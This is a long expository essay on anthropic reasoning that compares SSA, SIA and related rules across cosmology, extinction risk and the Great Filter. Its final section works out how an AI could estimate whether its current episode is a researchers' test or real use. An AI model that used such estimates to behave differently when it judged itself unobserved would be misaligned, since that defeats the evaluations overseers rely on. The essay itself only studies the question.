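Bostrom wants a class between the two extremes, but he has no formula for choosing it. According to Tomasik, Bostrom compares this to choosing a Bayesian prior, although some classes are clearly harder to defend than others. *Observation Selection Theory Applied* suggests that we can at least grade arguments by how much they depend on the choice of class, with the most rigorous depending on it least. The half-life measurement does well by this standard, because adding equal numbers of bystanders to the class on both theories leaves the odds at 999,999 to 1. The doomsday argument does badly, because it works only if the class includes our distant descendants and excludes most aliens.

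With such a test we can tell which conclusions to trust, but not what a particular person should believe when the class does matter. In those cases, Bostrom seems to choose the class to fit the answer he wants. In the original example, he can keep the woman at 50% after she sees the 1 by putting people who know that they are in room 1 in a class of their own. If we treat the painted doors in the same way, people who know that their door is blue also form their own class, and the woman with the blue door stays at 50%. But the right answer in that case is 10%, and Bostrom's own argument about science in a large universe depends on answers of that kind. He apparently needs a narrow class for the number and a wider one for the colour, although in both cases a woman opens a door and learns one fact about her room. If the class can vary this freely, the theory's plausible answers don't count in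 its favour.

Comparing reference classes to priors is a partial defence, since reasonable people can start with different priors without discrediting Bayesian reasoning. Neal answers that a prior expresses beliefs about the world, while a reference class expresses at most an ethical judgement, which should not affect our beliefs about matters of fact.

Choosing a reference class is more like choosing a prior than Neal allows, provided the class stays the same. Dividing by the size of the class has the same effect as changing the prior, and ordinary evidence can overwhelm either. Two people who disagree about the class will agree about the coin once they have looked at it. But someone who disputes a prior for asteroid strikes can point to craters, and it is hard to think of a comparable discovery that would show whether outsiders belong in the class. The comparison also doesn't justify a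 class that changes as one learns, because that would be like changing one's prior after seeing the evidence, which Bayesians do not allow.

Neal also narrows the choice by arguing that two people who have the same information and reason equally well should reach the same conclusions. He gives Sleeping Beauty a companion, the Prince, who wakes on both Monday and Tuesday however the coin lands and also forgets Monday. When the Prince wakes and finds Beauty awake, his credence in heads should be 1/3, because she was certain to be awake if the coin landed tails and had only an even chance of being awake if it landed heads. If Beauty counts only her own wakings, her credence is 1/2, and the two disagree even though they can discuss everything they know.

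Beauty and the Prince agree if they use a reference class that includes both of them. On heads, one of the three wakings in this class is Beauty's, and on tails, two of the four are, so her credence in heads is (1/3)/(1/3 + 1/2), or 2/5. The Prince arrives at the same figure. Neal finds 2/5 suspicious because neither side of the debate had proposed it and because it would change if there were more companions. As the class grows to include all human wakings, both their credences approach 1/3. A follower of SSA who wants to agree with well-informed friends therefore has a reason to include everyone she might discuss the question with, and in cases like this one, including them moves her answer towards SIA's.

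### Conditioning on every memory

Tomasik's view is that forecasters should ideally use everything they know, and that reference classes are useful because they make up for a lack of information, not because they have some deeper basis. In his example, someone wants to know how long her first marriage will last. She has no record of her own to go on, so she looks at other couples. With more data, she would look only at couples in her own country, then only at those of her age and education. With unlimited data, she would consider only people almost identical to herself.

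Under Neal's rule, full non-indexical conditioning (FNC), you condition on all your memories, down to the name of your kindergarten teacher, since irrelevant details do no harm. "Non-indexical" means that the evidence leaves out words such as "I" and "now". You take into account that *someone* with exactly these memories exists, but no further fact about which observer you are.

Neal uses an imaginary experiment to explain why the details matter. The number of subjects is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 20. Each subject goes to a separate room and tosses a coin three times. You are one of them, and you get heads, tails, tails. If your evidence were only that some subject got this sequence, the probability of 20 subjects would be 6.9% and the probability of one subject 0.9%. He thinks this is wrong, because the sequence you got should not change your beliefs about the number of subjects,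 and the fact that the experimenter recruited you should favour large numbers more strongly.

But you also know that the person who got the sequence has your hair colour, your taste in music and many of your other traits. The chance that somebody fits such a detailed description is almost exactly proportional to the number of subjects, so twenty subjects are now 20 times as likely as one (9.5% against 0.5%). Someone who reasoned that the experimenter had picked her from a large pool of candidates would get the same figures.

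FNC usually agrees with SIA because both multiply the prior by the number of people who could have had my memories. FNC also avoids the doomsday argument, because the chance that someone with my memories has my birth rank does not depend on how many people are born later.

The agreement requires many more possible sets of memories than people. In the example with the coin and rooms, suppose each person has one of k equally likely sets. The chance that someone has the woman's memories is 1/k on heads and 1 − (1 − 1/k)¹⁰ on tails. With a thousand possible sets, her credence in heads before seeing her number is 9.1%, as under SIA. With ten it is 13.3%, with two it is 33.4%, and if everyone must have the same memories it is 50%.

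The last figure is the same as the one SSA gives with the narrowest class, because FNC and SSA with that class treat a fully described world in the same way. They keep the world if someone in it has my memories and discard it if nobody does. FNC favours large populations only because a theory usually leaves the details open, and more of the detailed worlds it allows contain someone with my memories if the population is large.

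So in a large enough universe, FNC solves the freak-observer problem no better than the narrowest reference class does. Neal replies that such a universe would have to be unimaginably large. If each of the 100 billion neurons in a brain stores a single bit, the number of possible sets of memories is about 1 followed by 30 billion zeros. He estimates that the part of the universe we can observe contains at most 10⁴² observers, even if there is life around every star. He prefers to set aside universes large enough to contain duplicates, partly because they would cause problems for much of our other thinking. For example, if everything happens somewhere, it is unclear why anyone should strive for a good outcome here.

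Tomasik finds this unconvincing, since many physicists take an infinite universe seriously. He adds that FNC itself favours theories on which the universe is so large that FNC stops working, because they make it more likely that someone with my memories exists. He suggests adding a principle of indifference, under which I am equally likely to be any of the beings I can't distinguish from myself. If one multiverse contains universes with two different values of a constant, I can then conclude that I am probably in one where my measurement of it is correct. But I need something more, such as SIA, to tell which of two rival multiverses exists if both contain people with my memories.

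FNC also has a difficulty that doesn't depend on the size of the universe. Neal mentions that a fly might crawl up the wall on one of Beauty's wakings and down it on the other. Suppose, unrealistically, that nothing else could distinguish her wakings, and that each direction is equally likely. Before she notices the fly, someone with her experiences exists whichever way the coin lands, so FNC gives heads a credence of 1/2. The chance that she sees the fly crawl up on at least one waking is 1/2 on heads and 3/4 on tails, so if she sees this, her credence in heads falls to 2/5. The same happens if she sees it crawl down. She therefore knows before looking that her credence will fall whatever she sees, which breaks the rule that her current credence should equal the average of her possible later ones.

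Neal thinks exactly identical wakings may be impossible even in principle. A real Beauty would have a slightly different pulse and different passing thoughts each time, so her credence in heads would already be 1/3 before she noticed the fly, and the fly wouldn't change it. FNC therefore avoids the problem in practice, but its answer depends on details that seem irrelevant to the coin, whereas SIA gives 1/3 with or without them.

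Doing without a reference class still leaves some judgements about whom to count. Followers of SIA must decide which beings share their evidence, and followers of FNC must decide what it would take for someone to have their memories. Tomasik thinks this is easiest for a simple computer program, because one can compare its stored observations directly with another program's. It is harder for people. He imagines two men whose experiences are identical except that one has a small yellow duck at the edge of his vision. His brain processes the duck, but it never reaches his thoughts. Tomasik would treat the two men as indistinguishable, since neither could use the duck to tell which of them he is.

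### Adding the sampling step

Neal mentions in passing that SSA might come from "Full Indexical Conditioning", in which each person has a unique essence and conditions on having it. He regards such essences as mystical. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman take over the name and drop the essences. Under their version, full indexical conditioning (FIC), a reasoner called Alice conditions on two things, that she exists and that she is the one sampled:

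P(Alice exists and is sampled) = P(Alice exists) × P(Alice is sampled, given that she exists)

The first term is the one FNC uses. It is about nε if n people could have been Alice, each with a tiny chance ε. The second, the sampling term, is 1/R, where R is the size of the reference class. Their product is proportional to n/R, the fraction in the SSA formula, so FIC gives the same credences as SSA with the same class. The sampling term also removes the extra credence that FNC gives to crowded universes, including its high credence that life is common.

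FIC gives the same numbers as SSA but explains differently where they come from. Brewer and colleagues compare it to running a huge simulation in which living beings may or may not arise. If they do, the program picks one at random and prints out its details, which are the data. Alice can include everything about herself in the description, without reducing her evidence to "a Welsh person was sampled" or pretending that she once forgot she was Welsh and then found out.

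Their main example supposes that Alice was born in Wales and has spent her life in a jail cell. She has read about Wales and the United States but has no idea how many people live in either. If the class is the people of both countries, the likelihood is the number of Welsh people divided by the number in the two countries together, which is the Welsh share, f. Suppose that she began by thinking every value of f from 0 to 1 equally likely. Multiplying by f and rescaling gives a probability density of 2f. The probability that f is above 1/2, so that Wales is the larger country, is the area under this line from 1/2 to 1:

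1² − (1/2)² = 3/4

Before she took her birth into account, it was 1/2.

She is wrong about Wales, and someone born in Monaco who reasoned the same way would also give a probability of 3/4 that Monaco is larger than the United States. Brewer and colleagues accept this. Any statistical method misleads people who get unusual data, and few people are born in Monaco. In real life, other evidence about the sizes of countries would completely outweigh this argument.

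FIC does not avoid the doomsday argument. Alice's description includes her birth rank k, so she could fill only one place in history, and that place exists as long as the total number of humans N is at least k. For every such N, the existence term is ε and the sampling term is 1/N, so their product is ε/N. If she left out her birth rank, there would be N places for her and the existence term would be Nε, which would cancel the 1/N, but learning her rank would then bring in another factor of 1/N and give ε/N again.

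Brewer and colleagues say that this only mildly reduces the probability of very large totals. But between 200 billion and 200 trillion, the reduction is a factor of 1,000, the same factor that moved the optimist in the Carter-Leslie argument from 5% to 98%. They also accept the argument in reverse. If Alice knows that a disaster has left her the last human alive, her place at the end of history is evidence against a large past population. But they argue that she could hardly ever know that nobody else had survived, and that she would have far better evidence about the past than we have about the future.

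### Whether proportions remove the choice

The sampling term brings back the reference class, but Brewer and colleagues claim that which class is chosen does not affect any substantive conclusion, as long as it is large enough for the question. They give intuitive arguments for this and leave a formal theory for later work.

Suppose Alice enlarges her class to the whole of the United Kingdom and North America. The likelihood is now the number of Welsh people divided by the number in this larger group, which looks like a different result. But a share of a large group is a product of smaller shares:

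Welsh share of the total = UK share of the total × Welsh share of the UK

It is also the share of the total who live in Wales or the United States, multiplied by the Welsh share of those two countries' combined population. Alice's birth is therefore evidence that each share is large. The likelihood for the Welsh share of the two countries is still proportional to f, as it was with the smaller class. On this account, the result only seemed to depend on the class because the calculation used population sizes instead of proportions.

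The reference class must contain everyone the question is about. To estimate the Welsh share of the UK population, Alice must include everyone in the UK. If she includes only herself, the sampling term becomes 1 and FIC reduces to FNC.

The argument works only if the other shares in the product are unconnected to the one Alice is interested in. Suppose she knows that Wales and the United States have equal populations, and thinks it equally likely that each has one million people or that each has ten million. With the two countries as her class, the Welsh share is 1/2 either way, so she learns nothing. With the whole world as her class, and 8 billion people elsewhere, the Welsh share is 1 in 8,002 if each country has a million people and 10 in 8,020 if each has ten million, so the odds are about ten to one in favour of the larger populations. The results differ even though both classes contain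 everyone in the two countries she is asking about.

Enlarging the class multiplies the likelihood by the smaller class's share of the larger one. This makes no difference if the share is the same, on average, under every hypothesis, but in the example it is about ten times as large under one hypothesis as under the other. Adding outsiders changed the answers in the coin example because the share differed there too. If there had been ten times as many outsiders on tails as on heads, adding them would not have changed the answers.

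The same difficulty affects the factor of 1/N in the doomsday argument. Brewer and colleagues compare a class of *Homo sapiens* with a class of all members of the genus *Homo*, and treat our species' share of the genus as a separate quantity. But the other species in the genus are extinct, so their total will not grow as ours does. If they numbered 100 billion, comparing totals of 200 billion and 200 trillion for our own species would give a factor of 1,000 with the narrower class and about 667 with the wider one. That gap is modest, but adding a fixed population of a billion billion aliens to the wider class would bring its factor close to 1.

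Brewer and colleagues give a formula for cases where the shares are connected, and say that connected priors are the norm in applications of FIC. One can always make two classes agree by changing the priors to make up for the difference in class size. If Alice thought that a country ten times as large would come with a rest of the world ten times as large, the world class would keep her odds even. To that extent, working with proportions moves the choice of class into the priors. This is some progress, because a belief about how populations vary together is about the world, and a census could test it. It partly answers Neal's complaint that a reference class reflects no such belief.

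But Alice still has to choose a reference class. Even after she has settled what she believes about every population, including the 8 billion people elsewhere, one class leaves her at even odds and the other puts her at ten to one. Her priors are the same in both calculations, so she can't use them to choose between the classes.

Brewer and colleagues could reply that the two-country class was too small because the rest of the world mattered. "Large enough" would then mean including everyone whose numbers might affect the answer, which for most questions about the cosmos means every observer. Alice would again have to decide what counts as an observer, and she would also face Lacki's argument about solipsism. Brewer and colleagues grant that, if one uses FIC to ask which beings are conscious, solipsism best fits the evidence of being a conscious human. They call that evidence weak, but it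 favors being alone over being one of 117 billion conscious beings by a factor of 117 billion.

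## What each principle implies about the cosmos and about extinction

Since FIC matches SSA and FNC usually matches SIA, the four rules lead to two main sets of answers about the world. A reasoner reaches these answers by studying the physical evidence, settling her priors, and then taking into account that she exists and where she finds herself. The arithmetic is the same for a human and a machine, provided the machine counts as an observer.

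### Infinite worlds

Under SIA, she leans towards the larger of any two otherwise equally plausible universes, however large they are. Suppose she considers an endless series of theories, each with half the prior of the one before and a thousand times as many people like her. SIA then gives each theory 500 times the weight of the previous one. The weights have no finite total, so she can't turn them into probabilities. A theory with infinitely many people who might be her outweighs any theory with a finite number, even if she gives it a prior of only one in a billion.

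Adelstein thinks SIA even gives us strong reason to believe that every possible person exists, since this would guarantee our own existence. Similarly, he says, someone is more likely to name a particular number if they name all the numbers than if they name only some. He adds that several existing views of reality might imply that every possible person exists. David Lewis held that every possible world is real, the physicist Max Tegmark holds that every mathematical structure exists, and some theists think a good God would create everyone who could exist.

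This is hard to reconcile with ordinary expectations. If every possible person exists, some of them have exactly her memories and are about to see the laws of physics break down. She can dismiss that prospect only if such people are rare, and it is unclear what "rare" means in an infinite population. The economist Robin Hanson draws a more limited conclusion from SIA. In *Very Bad News*, he recalls that it leads him to expect a universe with nearly as many places for observers as there could be. Such a universe would probably be large enough to have undergone cosmic inflation at least once, which would help explain why time has a direction in our part of it.

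When two rival theories are both infinite, the SIA formula gives no answer. In a finite universe, SIA favours the theory that every Earth-like planet has life over the theory that one in a thousand does, by a thousand to one. In an infinite universe, both theories imply infinitely many people who might be the observer, and infinity divided by infinity has no definite value. Proportions in an infinite population also depend on the order in which people are counted. If the observer alternates between one person in a blue room and one in a red room, the share in blue rooms approaches 1/2. If she counts the same people in a repeating pattern of two blue and one red, it approaches 2/3. According to *Anthropic reasoning in infinite worlds*, existing formal versions of anthropic reasoning "fail spectacularly" in such cases and need extending.

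To get an answer, she needs a measure, which is a rule for giving relative weights to the parts of an infinite population. Bostrom, for example, suggests counting people within a finite region and letting the region grow. SIA then favours common life by a thousand to one again, because that theory puts a thousand times as many people in each region. But two infinite universes with the same density of people now tie, so SIA favours density and no longer favours size. This method also doesn't work for a multiverse whose universes have no distances between them. SSA needs a measure too, but its followers have less reason to believe in an infinite world.

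SSA favours small reference classes, in the sense that an observer gives a theory less credence if it fills her reference class with observers whose evidence differs from hers. Lacki's argument about solipsism is an extreme example.

Astronomy offers a less extreme case. The Sun is a G-type star, and the small, dim red stars called M dwarfs are far more common. Suppose two theories agree about how many observers live around G stars, but the first says that equally many live around M dwarfs, while the second says that 99% of all observers do. The chance that a random observer lives around a G star is 1/2 on the first theory and 1/100 on the second, so SSA shifts the odds by 50 to 1 toward the first theory. SIA doesn't change the odds, because both theories have the same number of observers around G stars.

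Brewer and colleagues use FIC and reach the same result as SSA, with two cautions. The calculation counts individuals, so our position might show only that civilisations around G stars have more members, not that there are more such civilisations. Life around M dwarfs could also lie mostly in the future. Our date is evidence about when that life occurs only if we think life follows a similar timetable around both kinds of star.

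### How common life is

Brewer and colleagues also ask what someone could learn about life elsewhere purely from her own existence. In their model, the universe has N sites where life could arise, such as habitable planets. Life arises at each site with probability θ, and where there is life, conscious observers arise with probability φ. There is a tiny probability ε that such an observer has all her characteristics. The two rules give her evidence these probabilities:

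FNC: approximately N × θ × φ × ε

FIC: ε × [1 − (1 − θφ)ᴺ]

Under FNC, doubling θ makes her evidence twice as likely. Under FIC, the sampling term cancels this advantage and, apart from ε, leaves only the probability that at least one observer arises somewhere.

She doesn't know even roughly how large θ is, so Brewer and colleagues spread her prior evenly over its orders of magnitude. A value between 1/100 and 1/10 is then as likely as one between a ten-billionth and a billionth. This makes her prior density proportional to 1/θ. FNC multiplies it by θ, so every value from almost 0 to 1 becomes equally likely. Only a thousandth of that range lies below 0.001, so even without ever having seen the sky, she would be 99.9% sure that life arises on more than one suitable site in a thousand.

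To compare the rules numerically, let p be the combined probability that a site produces observers. Suppose there are 10²² sites and her prior for p is spread evenly over orders of magnitude, down to 10⁻³⁰.

| | Credence that p is above 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Before she considers her existence | 10% |
| Under FNC or SIA | 99.9% |
| Under FIC or SSA | about 13% |

FIC counts only against values of p below about 1 in 10²², at which there would probably be no observers anywhere. Brewer and colleagues think this is the right amount to learn, and they see the FNC result as another case of the presumptuous philosopher. A follower of SIA can reply that 99.9% is only her credence before she looks at the sky, and that she will revise it if space turns out to be empty.

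The rules also disagree about how much we can learn from when life began. Life seems to have appeared within about half a billion years of Earth's formation, which some people take as a sign that it starts easily. Suppose each planet stays habitable for ten billion years, and life starts at a rate of either once every 500 million years or once every million billion years. By the formula that Brewer and colleagues derive from FIC, the evidence favours the faster rate by only about 7 to 1. The early date is weak evidence because even an extremely rare accident, if it happens, is as likely to happen early in the habitable period as late. Under FNC or SIA, the odds for the faster rate rise to about 740,000 to 1, because it also produces life on far more planets.

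### Whether intelligence is hard to build

Evidence about how easily intelligence evolves may also indicate how hard it is to build. Some have argued that if a blind process could produce human intelligence, human engineers should be able to as well. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom point out in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) that this argument ignores the observation selection effect, since anyone who considers the question lives on a planet where intelligence evolved.

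Suppose that intelligence evolves either on one living planet in a hundred or on one in a hundred billion, and that the universe is large enough to contain observers either way. Under SSA, with all observers in the reference class, the fact that we evolved favours neither hypothesis, but under SIA it favours the first by a billion to one. Shulman and Bostrom therefore find that the objection loses all or some of its force, depending on how the dispute about anthropic reasoning is resolved.

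A follower of SSA can still use evidence that is less affected by selection, such as the problem-solving abilities of octopuses and crows. Observers must have intelligent ancestors, but they don't have to share their planet with other intelligent animals. Octopuses and crows evolved their abilities separately from us, which suggests that at least some of the steps towards intelligence are not flukes. The timing of the steps in our own ancestry is weaker evidence of how difficult they were. If several steps are all very unlikely, then on the few planets where all of them happen in time, they will on average be evenly spaced, however unlikely each one is.

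Even if SIA is right, intelligence may be easier to evolve than to build. Evolution had billions of years and enormous populations, so a search that succeeds on most planets might still be impractical in a laboratory. AI progress since 2012 is also much more direct evidence about what engineers can do than anything we can infer from evolution.

### The silent sky

If life is as common as SIA suggests, it is surprising that we see no sign of anyone else, especially if civilisations can spread. Michael Hart in 1975 and Frank Tipler in 1980 argued that self-copying machines could have crossed our galaxy many times by now. Since none has taken over the Solar System, they concluded that nobody in the galaxy has ever launched one.

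*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) extends the same argument to the whole universe with a deliberately simple model. Each galaxy has a small, constant chance of starting an "infection", which spreads outwards at a fixed speed and leaves no room for new observers. If infections could have started from 4.5 billion years after the big bang and travel at a tenth of the speed of light, infections from only about one galaxy in a million would have filled half the universe by now, even allowing for the expansion of space. At almost the speed of light, one galaxy in a billion would be enough.

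Kipping finds that under SSA we can infer little about how full the universe is. Even if infections had filled 99.9% of it, all observers would live in the remaining gaps, so we should not be surprised to live in one.

Under SIA, the number of observers matters. Kipping assumes that they arise at a rate proportional to λ, the rate at which galaxies produce infections, and only in the part of space that is still empty. That part is e^(−kλ) of the whole, where k depends on the speed of the infections and when they could begin. The SIA weight is therefore:

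weight ∝ λ × e^(−kλ)

This is greatest when kλ = 1, at which point infections have filled 1 − 1/e of the universe, or about 63%. If λ were lower, there would be fewer civilisations, and if it were higher, they would have less room.

But 63% is only where the weight is greatest, and her credence also depends on her prior. If she spreads her prior for λ evenly over orders of magnitude, as in the calculation about life, SIA makes every filled fraction from 0 to 100% equally likely. This is still a big change, because before she applied SIA, nearly all her credence was in universes that are almost empty or almost full, since only a narrow band of rates gives anything in between. Kipping also makes a rough estimate that counts observer-moments and includes the future. It favours high rates, which would mean that we have neighbours but the universe will soon fill up.

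Kipping argues that the silence gives followers of SIA a reason to believe in infections. If infections were impossible, SIA would favour a crowded universe, and astronomers have seen no sign of one, though they have searched only a small part of the sky. Something must therefore be limiting the number of visible civilisations. Kipping grants that infections are not the only possible cause, since most civilisations might die out soon after they reach our stage.

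### The Great Filter

Hanson uses the term "Great Filter" for whatever prevents nearly all dead matter from becoming a civilisation that spreads through space. Since the space near us looks dead, some step from dead matter to such a civilisation must be very unlikely. That step may be behind us, for example if life hardly ever begins, or still ahead. In *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter*, Grace (2010) applies SSA, SIA and FNC to this question and finds that all three can raise the estimated risk of human extinction.

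*Very Bad News* illustrates her argument from SIA with three possible worlds, each containing three planets. The filter comes before life in the first world, before intelligence in the second, and before space colonisation in the third. One planet reaches our stage in each of the first two worlds, and all three do in the third. If the worlds were equally likely to begin with, SIA raises the probability that the filter is ahead of us from 1/3 to 3/5.

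The shift is much greater with more realistic numbers. Suppose that either a thousand or a million civilisations in some large region of space reach our stage, and that in both cases a hundred go on to colonise space, few enough that we would not have noticed any.

| | Early filter | Late filter |
|---|---|---|
| Civilisations that reach our stage | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Civilisations that colonise space | 100 | 100 |
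| Chance that a civilisation at our stage will colonise space | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Prior | 50% | 50% |
| Credence under SIA | 0.1% | 99.9% |

Averaged over the two hypotheses, our chance of colonising space is about 5% with the priors and about 1 in 5,000 under SIA. (This assumes that civilisations at our stage have about the same number of people.)

*SIA and the two dimensional doomsday argument* discusses why SIA cancels the ordinary doomsday argument but not this one. In the ordinary argument, the additional people are born after us, and we know from our birth rank that we are not among them. With a late filter, they live on other planets at the same stage of development as us, so knowing our own stage doesn't rule out our being any of them.

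Without SIA, we could explain the empty sky by supposing that life almost never begins. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* cites a 2018 estimate by Sandberg and colleagues, in which the uncertainty about how often life begins spans more than 200 orders of magnitude. That leaves a good chance that we are alone, so the empty sky need not be strong evidence of danger ahead. This offers little reassurance under SIA, which counts overwhelmingly against theories on which life is so rare.

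SSA can lead to a similar conclusion. In *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future*, a summary of her thesis, Grace says that the three rules "basically agree", though the result under SSA depends on the reference class. If the class contains only people at our stage, the odds in the table stay even under SSA. Now suppose the class also includes the colonists, and each civilisation in space has a million times as many people as one at our stage. The share of the class at our stage is then about 1 in 100,000 with an early filter and 1 in 100 with a late one, which favours the late filter by about 990 to 1. This is the doomsday argument extended to other civilisations. Including less developed creatures in the class also favours a weaker filter in the past, since more of those creatures would then have had successors like us.

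*SIA won't doom you* objects that Grace's argument leaves out time. We know roughly how old the galaxy is, so civilisations that arise at a very different date don't share our evidence. Timing makes no difference if a late filter means a thousand times as many civilisations in every period. But suppose that with a late filter, most of the million civilisations arose billions of years ago and only 2,000 arise at about our time, while with an early filter, all thousand arise at about our time. SIA would then favour the late filter by only two to one.

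Adelstein accepts that SIA favours a late filter, because more people exist at our stage if the filter is late. He says this may be bad news but is no objection to SIA. He also doubts that it means we are doomed, because SIA favours an infinite population, and an infinite universe contains the same number of people whether the filter is early or late. If every possible person exists, SIA also implies nothing about what share of them live in universes like ours.

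This reply treats the two populations as equal only because both are infinite, and by that standard SIA can't favour common life over rare life either. To make such comparisons, SIA's followers need a measure such as the number of people in each region of space. With that measure, a late filter again means a thousand times as many people at our stage, so Grace's argument still works.

Adelstein also suggests that if many civilisations survive, they might run vast numbers of simulations of earlier people, so most people who seem to be at our stage would be in worlds where survival is common. A commenter on *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* reports that SIA no longer implies doom once a model includes such simulations. A reader commenting on *Very Bad News* says that Shulman and Bostrom largely dismiss Grace's conclusion because the same reasoning would imply that we live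 in a simulation.

A disaster can be part of the filter only if it leaves space looking empty. Adelstein's example of a late filter is AI that wipes out the civilisation that builds it, but such an AI qualifies only if it doesn't then colonise space itself. For this reason, a commenter on Grace's summary concludes that SIA makes AI less of a concern relative to other risks to humanity's survival. This conclusion is weaker if the AI would spread at almost the speed of light, like the fastest of Kipping's infections. We would then have little warning before it arrived, so an empty sky would not show that such AIs are rare.

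### Records of past catastrophes

We can also estimate the risk of extinction from the geological record, but nobody could find evidence that a catastrophe had permanently ended life on their own planet. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom called these unobservable histories the "anthropic shadow", and argued that it leads us to underestimate the frequency of events that might kill everyone. Tegmark and Bostrom had made a more extreme claim in 2005, that if intelligent observers take at least 4.6 billion years to appear, the Earth's survival for that long does not let us reject even the hypothesis that planets like ours are typically sterilised every thousand years.

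*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) argues that the anthropic shadow makes essentially no difference to our estimates. Thomas imagines a planet on which a supervolcano may erupt before each generation, and each eruption may end all life. Jack, in a late generation, knows how often an eruption is fatal and wants to estimate how often eruptions happen. Thomas thinks Jack should use the frequency of eruptions in the record, because two effects cancel out.

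Suppose that half of all eruptions are fatal and that Jack belongs to the thousandth generation. The record shows ten eruptions, none of them fatal, and he wonders whether the chance of an eruption before each generation is 1% or 2%.

| Evidence | Shift in the odds |
|---|---|
| Life has survived for a thousand generations | 154 to 1 in favour of 1% |
| There were ten eruptions, given that life survived | 6.8 to 1 in favour of 2% |
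| Both together | 23 to 1 in favour of 1% |

Planets that survive tend to have had fewer eruptions than usual, so given Jack's survival, the record suggests that the true rate is higher than 1%. But survival itself is much more likely if eruptions are rare. Together, the record and Jack's survival best fit an eruption rate of 1%, the same as the observed frequency. Thomas believes that those who warn about the anthropic shadow focus on the effect of the record and neglect the effect of survival.

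Thomas also reconsiders the net that catches only large fish. If somebody designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, its large holes are evidence that the pond has no small fish. Likewise, Jack could not have found a fatal eruption in his past, but his being there to look may still be evidence about eruptions.

How much our planet's survival tells us about the rate of sterilising catastrophes can depend on the choice between SSA and SIA. Take Tegmark and Bostrom's assumption that observers need 4.6 billion years to appear, and compare an average of one sterilisation every billion years with one every hundred million. A planet has about a 1% chance of lasting long enough at the lower rate, and about 1 chance in 10²⁰ at the higher one. If the universe has 10²² suitable planets, about a hundred will survive even at the higher rate, so there will almost certainly be observers either way.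 Under SSA, with only these observers in the reference class, our planet's survival is no evidence about the rate, because every observer lives on a planet that survived. SIA favours the lower rate by about 10¹⁸ to 1, because that many times more planets reach our stage.

SSA doesn't fully support Tegmark and Bostrom, however. If sterilisations happened every thousand years, a planet's chance of going 4.6 billion years without one would be about 1 in 10²'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. Unless the universe is infinite or unimaginably large, there would be no observers, and SSA counts against hypotheses under which there are none.

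Thomas supports his view by comparing Jack with Jill, who lives on Mars, where there is no risk of extinction. Jill would have been there to study the Earth whatever happened to it, so she can treat its survival as evidence that fatal eruptions are rare. Thomas thinks Jack should reach the same estimate. The same comparison can be made in the sterilisation example if every endangered planet has a safe neighbour like Mars. A follower of SSA on an endangered planet who includes only observers on such planets in her reference class will learn nothing from her planet's survival, while her neighbour will learn a great deal from it. If she adds the safe neighbours to the class, her answer moves close to that of SIA. Belief in the anthropic shadow therefore depends on a narrow reference class as well as a large universe.

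### The shifts compared

The table gives the change in the odds under each rule, using the numbers from the examples.

| Question | Shift under SSA | Shift under SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Is the universe finite or infinite, if the share of observers like us is the same? | None | Entirely towards infinite |
| Do M dwarfs have half of all observers or 99%, if the number around G stars is the same? | 50 to 1 for half | None |
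| Do more than one in 1,000 suitable sites produce observers? | From 10% to about 13% | From 10% to 99.9% |
| Does life start every 500 million years or every million billion years? | 7 to 1 for the faster rate | 740,000 to 1 for the faster rate |
| Does intelligence evolve on one living planet in a hundred or one in a hundred billion? | None | A billion to 1 for one in a hundred |
| Will there be 200 billion humans or 200 trillion? | 1,000 to 1 for 200 billion, if the class is all humans | None |
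| Do a thousand civilisations reach our stage or a million, if a hundred colonise space either way? | None if the class is people at our stage; about 990 to 1 for a million if it includes colonists | 1,000 to 1 for a million |
| Are planets sterilised every billion years or every hundred million? | None, if the class is observers on endangered planets | About 10¹⁸ to 1 for every billion years |

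## What each principle tells an AI about its own situation

Most puzzles about self-locating belief need an elaborate set-up, such as a drug that erases memories or a machine that creates people in numbered rooms, but an AI system can face the same uncertainty routinely. Its operators may run many copies at once, each copy may start with little or no memory of earlier conversations, and the text it receives may not include the date. It may also be unable to tell whether it is helping someone with a real problem or doing a test that researchers invented to see how it behaves. Even if it knew exactly how many tests and real tasks there were, it might not know which of them it was doing now.

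Some products reduce the uncertainty by storing notes between conversations or stating the date at the start. But a test could include invented notes or an old date, so the AI has to decide how much to trust them.

Suppose that an AI does not know the date. Its makers will withdraw it after either one month or twelve, with equal probability, and it has the same number of conversations every month. If its reference class is all its own conversations, SSA gives a credence of 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/12, or 54%, that this is the first month. Under SIA, the longer run gets twelve times the weight of the shorter one, so the credence is only 2/13, or 15%. If the AI then learns that this is the first month, SSA makes withdrawal after one month 92% likely, by the same reasoning as the doomsday argument, while SIA returns to even odds.

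### Whether this episode is a test

Here, an episode means one conversation or task from start to finish. Suppose an AI knows that researchers run 1,000 test episodes that look exactly like the one it is in. It thinks the number of real episodes that look the same is equally likely to be 1,000 or 999,000.

| | Few real episodes | Many real episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Test episodes | 1,000 | 1,000 |
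| Real episodes | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Share of episodes that are tests | 50% | 0.1% |
| Credence in this hypothesis under SSA | 50% | 50% |
| Credence in this hypothesis under SIA | 0.2% | 99.8% |

The AI's credence that it is in a test is the average of the two shares, weighted by its credence in each hypothesis:

SSA: 50% × 50% + 50% × 0.1% = about 25%

SIA: 0.2% × 50% + 99.8% × 0.1% = about 0.2%

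The SSA figure assumes that the reference class contains only these episodes. If the AI then learns that it is in a test, SSA favours the smaller number of real episodes by 500 to 1, while SIA makes the two numbers equally likely again.

SIA can also make a test more likely than SSA does. Suppose instead that there are 1,000 real episodes, and that the number of tests is either 1,000 or 999,000. The AI's credence that this is a test is then about 75% under SSA and 99.8% under SIA. SIA favours whichever hypothesis has more episodes like this one, whether the extra ones are real or not. If tests were the same share of episodes on both hypotheses, both rules would give that share as the credence in a test, however unsure the AI was about the total number of episodes.

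They also agree once the AI knows the counts. If the developers tell it that there are 1,000 real episodes of this kind, both rules give a 50% chance that it is in a test. If the number is 999,000, both give 0.1%. The rules therefore disagree only about how to weigh the two hypotheses.

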